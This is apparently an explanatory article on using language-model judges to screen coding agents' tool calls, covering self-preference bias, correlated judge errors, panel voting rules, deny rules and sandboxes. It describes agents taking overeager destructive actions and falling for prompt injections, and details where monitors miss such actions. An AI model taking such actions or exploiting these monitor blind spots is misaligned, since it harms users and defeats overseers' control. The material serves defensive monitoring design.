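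The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection. The bias also made them worse at telling good patches from bad ones. In a new conversation, a model rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when it rated its own patch in the next turn and 89% when it did so in the same answer. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

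Telling the model in words that it had written the patch made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. The bias depended mostly on the structure of the conversation, so a fresh conversation largely avoids it. Codex's judge runs separately from the acting model, and so does Claude Code's when Claude Code sends the judge a separate request. It is unclear how Claude Code's newer server review presents the action. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple scenarios, so the size of the bias in long sessions is unknown.

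Starting a fresh conversation doesn't remove a judge's preference for related models. In *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged whether agents had fallen for prompt injections. Its leniency relative to judges from Anthropic and Google was 2.4 percentage points greater for agents built on GPT models than for other agents. *AURA-Eval* (2026), also about agents' actions, found no detectable effect. Its panel had three judges, and replacing the one from the same vendor as the tested model changed the share of sessions rated safe by at most 2.0 percentage points. The two results are compatible, because each test used only 250 sessions and the other two judges on the panel would have diluted any bias.

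Most of the remaining evidence is about grading text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 comparisons among four families of downloadable models, in which no judge saw its own answers. It measured bias by comparing the support a family's answers got from their own family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges, because counting how often a judge picks its own family would make a family with good answers look biased. Support from the family's own judge was higher in all four families, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of the effect was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge.

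Other results on text vary. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. However, this average includes cases where a judge ranked its own answer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most judges favoured themselves even when the criteria were objective, and that a committee of judges from five families reduced the bias. But *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such preference between GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 under a fixed marking scheme.

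Favouritism towards models from its own family therefore seems a modest problem for a judge that reads each action in a fresh conversation and applies written rules. Two points of extra leniency would matter less than the 17% of overeager actions that Anthropic's judge missed. Misunderstandings that the judge shares with the agent could matter more than favouritism, and a test for favouritism wouldn't detect them if models from every family misread the same request.

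### Two judges that each miss 17%

Suppose two judges each miss a share p of dangerous actions, and the software blocks an action if either objects. A dangerous action then gets through only if both miss it. If r is the correlation between their errors on dangerous actions, this happens at a rate of

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the rate for unrelated errors, and the second adds the overlap. When two judges have the same error rate, r equals Goel and colleagues' similarity measure for two-way verdicts.

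The table uses p = 17% and a false positive rate of 0.4% for each judge. It applies the same r to false positives, although in practice the two correlations could differ.

| Correlation of errors | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One judge only | 17% | 0.4% |
| r = 0 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| r = 0.39 | 8.4% | 0.6% |
| r = 0.5 | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| r = 1 | 17% | 0.4% |

The value 0.39 is the average correlation between pairs of judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Across that range, adding a second judge would leave a miss rate of 5% to 11%, which is a useful reduction but well above the 2.9% that multiplying the two miss rates suggests. The correlation for tool calls could be quite different.

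A team can estimate r by running both judges on the same labelled cases. If each judge missed nine of 52 dangerous actions, and five of those misses were the same, r would be about 0.46. One more or one fewer shared miss would change r by 0.13, so a set of this size gives only a rough estimate.

The formula also applies when different users rely on different judges. If all users rely on one judge that always gives the same verdict on a new kind of dangerous action, there is a 17% chance that it approves the action for everyone. If half the users switch to a second judge, that chance falls to 9.9% at r = 0.5, but the chance that the action is approved for at least half of them rises to 24%. The average number of misses stays the same, whereas using two judges on every call would reduce both the average and the chance of a universal failure.

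Judges can also make the same errors because they receive the same evidence, such as the identically worded dangerous and harmless commands in the YoloFS-Ext tests. A vague request creates a similar problem, which engineers met in the older practice of having several teams write the same program independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that such programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because programmers with similar training misread a specification in the same way. Later work found that several versions could still be useful, even though their failures weren't independent.

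It may therefore help to give the second judge different evidence. For example, if only one judge read tool outputs, a misleading web page couldn't influence both. Codex's judge reads tool outputs, and Claude Code's doesn't.

### Panels and ways to combine their verdicts

Interest in panels grew with *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families graded text better than one large judge, with less bias towards its members' own outputs and at less than a seventh of the cost.

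Newer results are less encouraging. On one dataset, a majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two others, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the correlation between them. Nine judges with r = 0.391 have 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

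Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found only about two effective votes among 32 models. In small panels, replacing one or two of the strongest members with weaker models that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about weak members. They tested panels of one to six judges on 492 database queries written by language models, and accepted a query only if every judge approved it. Larger panels let fewer faulty queries through but also rejected more good ones, and panels with weak members tended to do worst. The different voting rules may explain the disagreement, because a majority can outvote a weak judge's mistaken objection, but when approval must be unanimous, that objection is enough to block the action.

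The next table compares the rules, assuming for simplicity that the judges return the same verdict on half of all cases and that their errors are unrelated on the other half. This gives r = 0.5. Each judge again has a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false positive rate.

| Rule | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Judge requests per call | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 17% | 0.4% | 1 | One verdict |
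| Two judges, any objection blocks | 9.9% | 0.6% | 2 | The slower judge |
| Three judges, any objection blocks | 8.7% | 0.8% | 3 | The slowest judge |
| Three judges, majority | 12.3% | 0.2% | 3 | Until two agree |
| Second judge for doubtful approvals | About 13.5% | 0.4% to 0.6% | 1.05 | Two verdicts in a row for doubtful calls |

The last row also assumes that the first judge gives uncertain verdicts on 5% of calls, and that these calls include half of its misses. Running two judges at the same time would add little delay for a programmer waiting for a command, but it would roughly double the cost if both models have the same price.

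Blocking a call when any judge objects suits actions that nobody can undo. A third judge adds little, since most of the remaining errors are cases that all the judges misread. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) describes an example with models' written reasoning instead of tool calls. The researchers combined five monitors, using models from three companies and several sets of instructions, and counted a case as detected if any monitor caught it. The combination still didn't catch the missed cases.

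A majority vote suits a team whose main problem is false alarms, but it can also make an error more common when most judges share it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges often gave a one-sided verdict on claims with conflicting evidence. On one dataset, a single judge did this in 84.0% of such cases, and a majority vote of three judges did it in 88.7%. A second dataset showed no such increase.

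The judges also have to decide separately. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) tested six downloadable models that voted on whether content was unsafe. When all six first saw the same message giving the wrong answer, the panel flagged every harmless item tested, but it missed about as many unsafe items as it did without the message. A second judge that reads the first one's verdict is therefore a poor check on it.

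Asking a second judge only about doubtful cases is cheapest, but it depends on the first judge being unsure when it is wrong. If the first judge confidently treats "clean up the PR" as consent, the case never reaches the second. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cheap model graded text first and passed some cases to a stronger one. On most of the nine test panels, this combination matched the best judge at less than half its cost. Its average gain in accuracy over the best single judge never exceeded 1.5 percentage points, and on six panels it did worse.

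A second review can also cover blocked calls instead of approved ones. In Claude Code's March design, the same model reconsidered the calls it had flagged, and this second stage removed most of the false alarms but released few of the flagged exfiltration attempts. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools that search for security holes, dismisses two prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency", which is too strong a claim for this design.

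### Reasons to keep one judge

A single configuration is easier to test. With two judges, a team has to measure each one and how much their errors overlap, and repeat the overlap measurement whenever either model changes. The team also has to watch two retirement dates and two sources of drift. If the software blocks a call whenever a verdict is missing, an outage at either provider can stop the agent. A second provider also receives the users' messages and commands, which some companies won't allow.

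One judge is also easier to explain and repair. If it keeps blocking uploads to a company server, someone can add the server to its trusted list. With two judges, the company has to find out which one blocked the upload, and a correction that works for one model may not work for the other.

Improving a single judge can reduce missed attacks by a similar amount to adding a second one. On Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, Anthropic cut its judge's miss rate from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving it more context. Adding a second judge with the same 12% miss rate, and errors correlated with the first judge's at r = 0.39, would have cut the combined miss rate to about 5.6% but doubled the number of judge requests per tool call. A team could do both, although the added context and the second judge might correct some of the same mistakes.

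The argument for one judge is strongest when the available second judge is weak. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 as a judge of agents' actions and found that it missed 46% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. Suppose a team added a judge with those error rates to one that misses 17% of dangerous calls and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 calls, 100 of them dangerous, the pair would miss about 15 at r = 0.39, compared with 17 for the first judge alone. False alarms would rise from about 400 to 10,000 or more. A judge designed for tool calls should do better, but a low price alone is a bad reason to add a second judge.

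If a team does want a second model, it should look for one that is strong where the first is weak. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that a second judge from the same family corrected only a fraction of the first one's biased answers, and that which model from another family worked best depended on the bias. If the first judge tends to read too much into loose wording, the team should compare candidates on loosely worded cases instead of on general accuracy.

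### A second model or a different kind of check

A fixed rule makes different mistakes from a model. If a company denies every force-push, no loosely worded request can get one through, but the rule also blocks legitimate force-pushes.

Suppose 6 of the 17 dangerous calls a judge misses are force-pushes, and programmers request 50 legitimate force-pushes in the same 100,000 calls. If the rule recognises every force-push, it removes 6 misses and adds at most 50 false alarms. At r = 0.5, a second judge as good as the first would remove about 7 misses and add about 200 false alarms. In this example, the rule catches almost as many dangerous calls as the second judge, adds practically no delay or cost per call, and doesn't drift. Its advantage would disappear if the misses were spread over dozens of kinds of action.

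Rules can also use more than the text of a command. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), researchers ran simple rule-based checks on the agent's current plan and the proposed arguments before each tool call. A check could pass the call, block it or return instructions for correcting it. If the agent used up its retries, the software blocked the call and alerted a person.

A sandbox reduces the harm from a miss but not the number of misses. If an agent can't reach the production database, it can't delete it, whether one judge or five approve the deletion. A trial run in an isolated copy, as in Caper, adds evidence about what a command does, which another model reading the same text can't supply. Neither a sandbox nor a trial run can establish what the user meant.

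A company that already has a judge would therefore probably gain more by writing deny rules for the few actions it can't tolerate, and removing access its agents don't need, before adding a second model. A second model is more useful for the ambiguous cases that remain, such as whether a request to "clean up old branches" includes branches on the server. The agent could also ask the user before taking an action that can't be undone.
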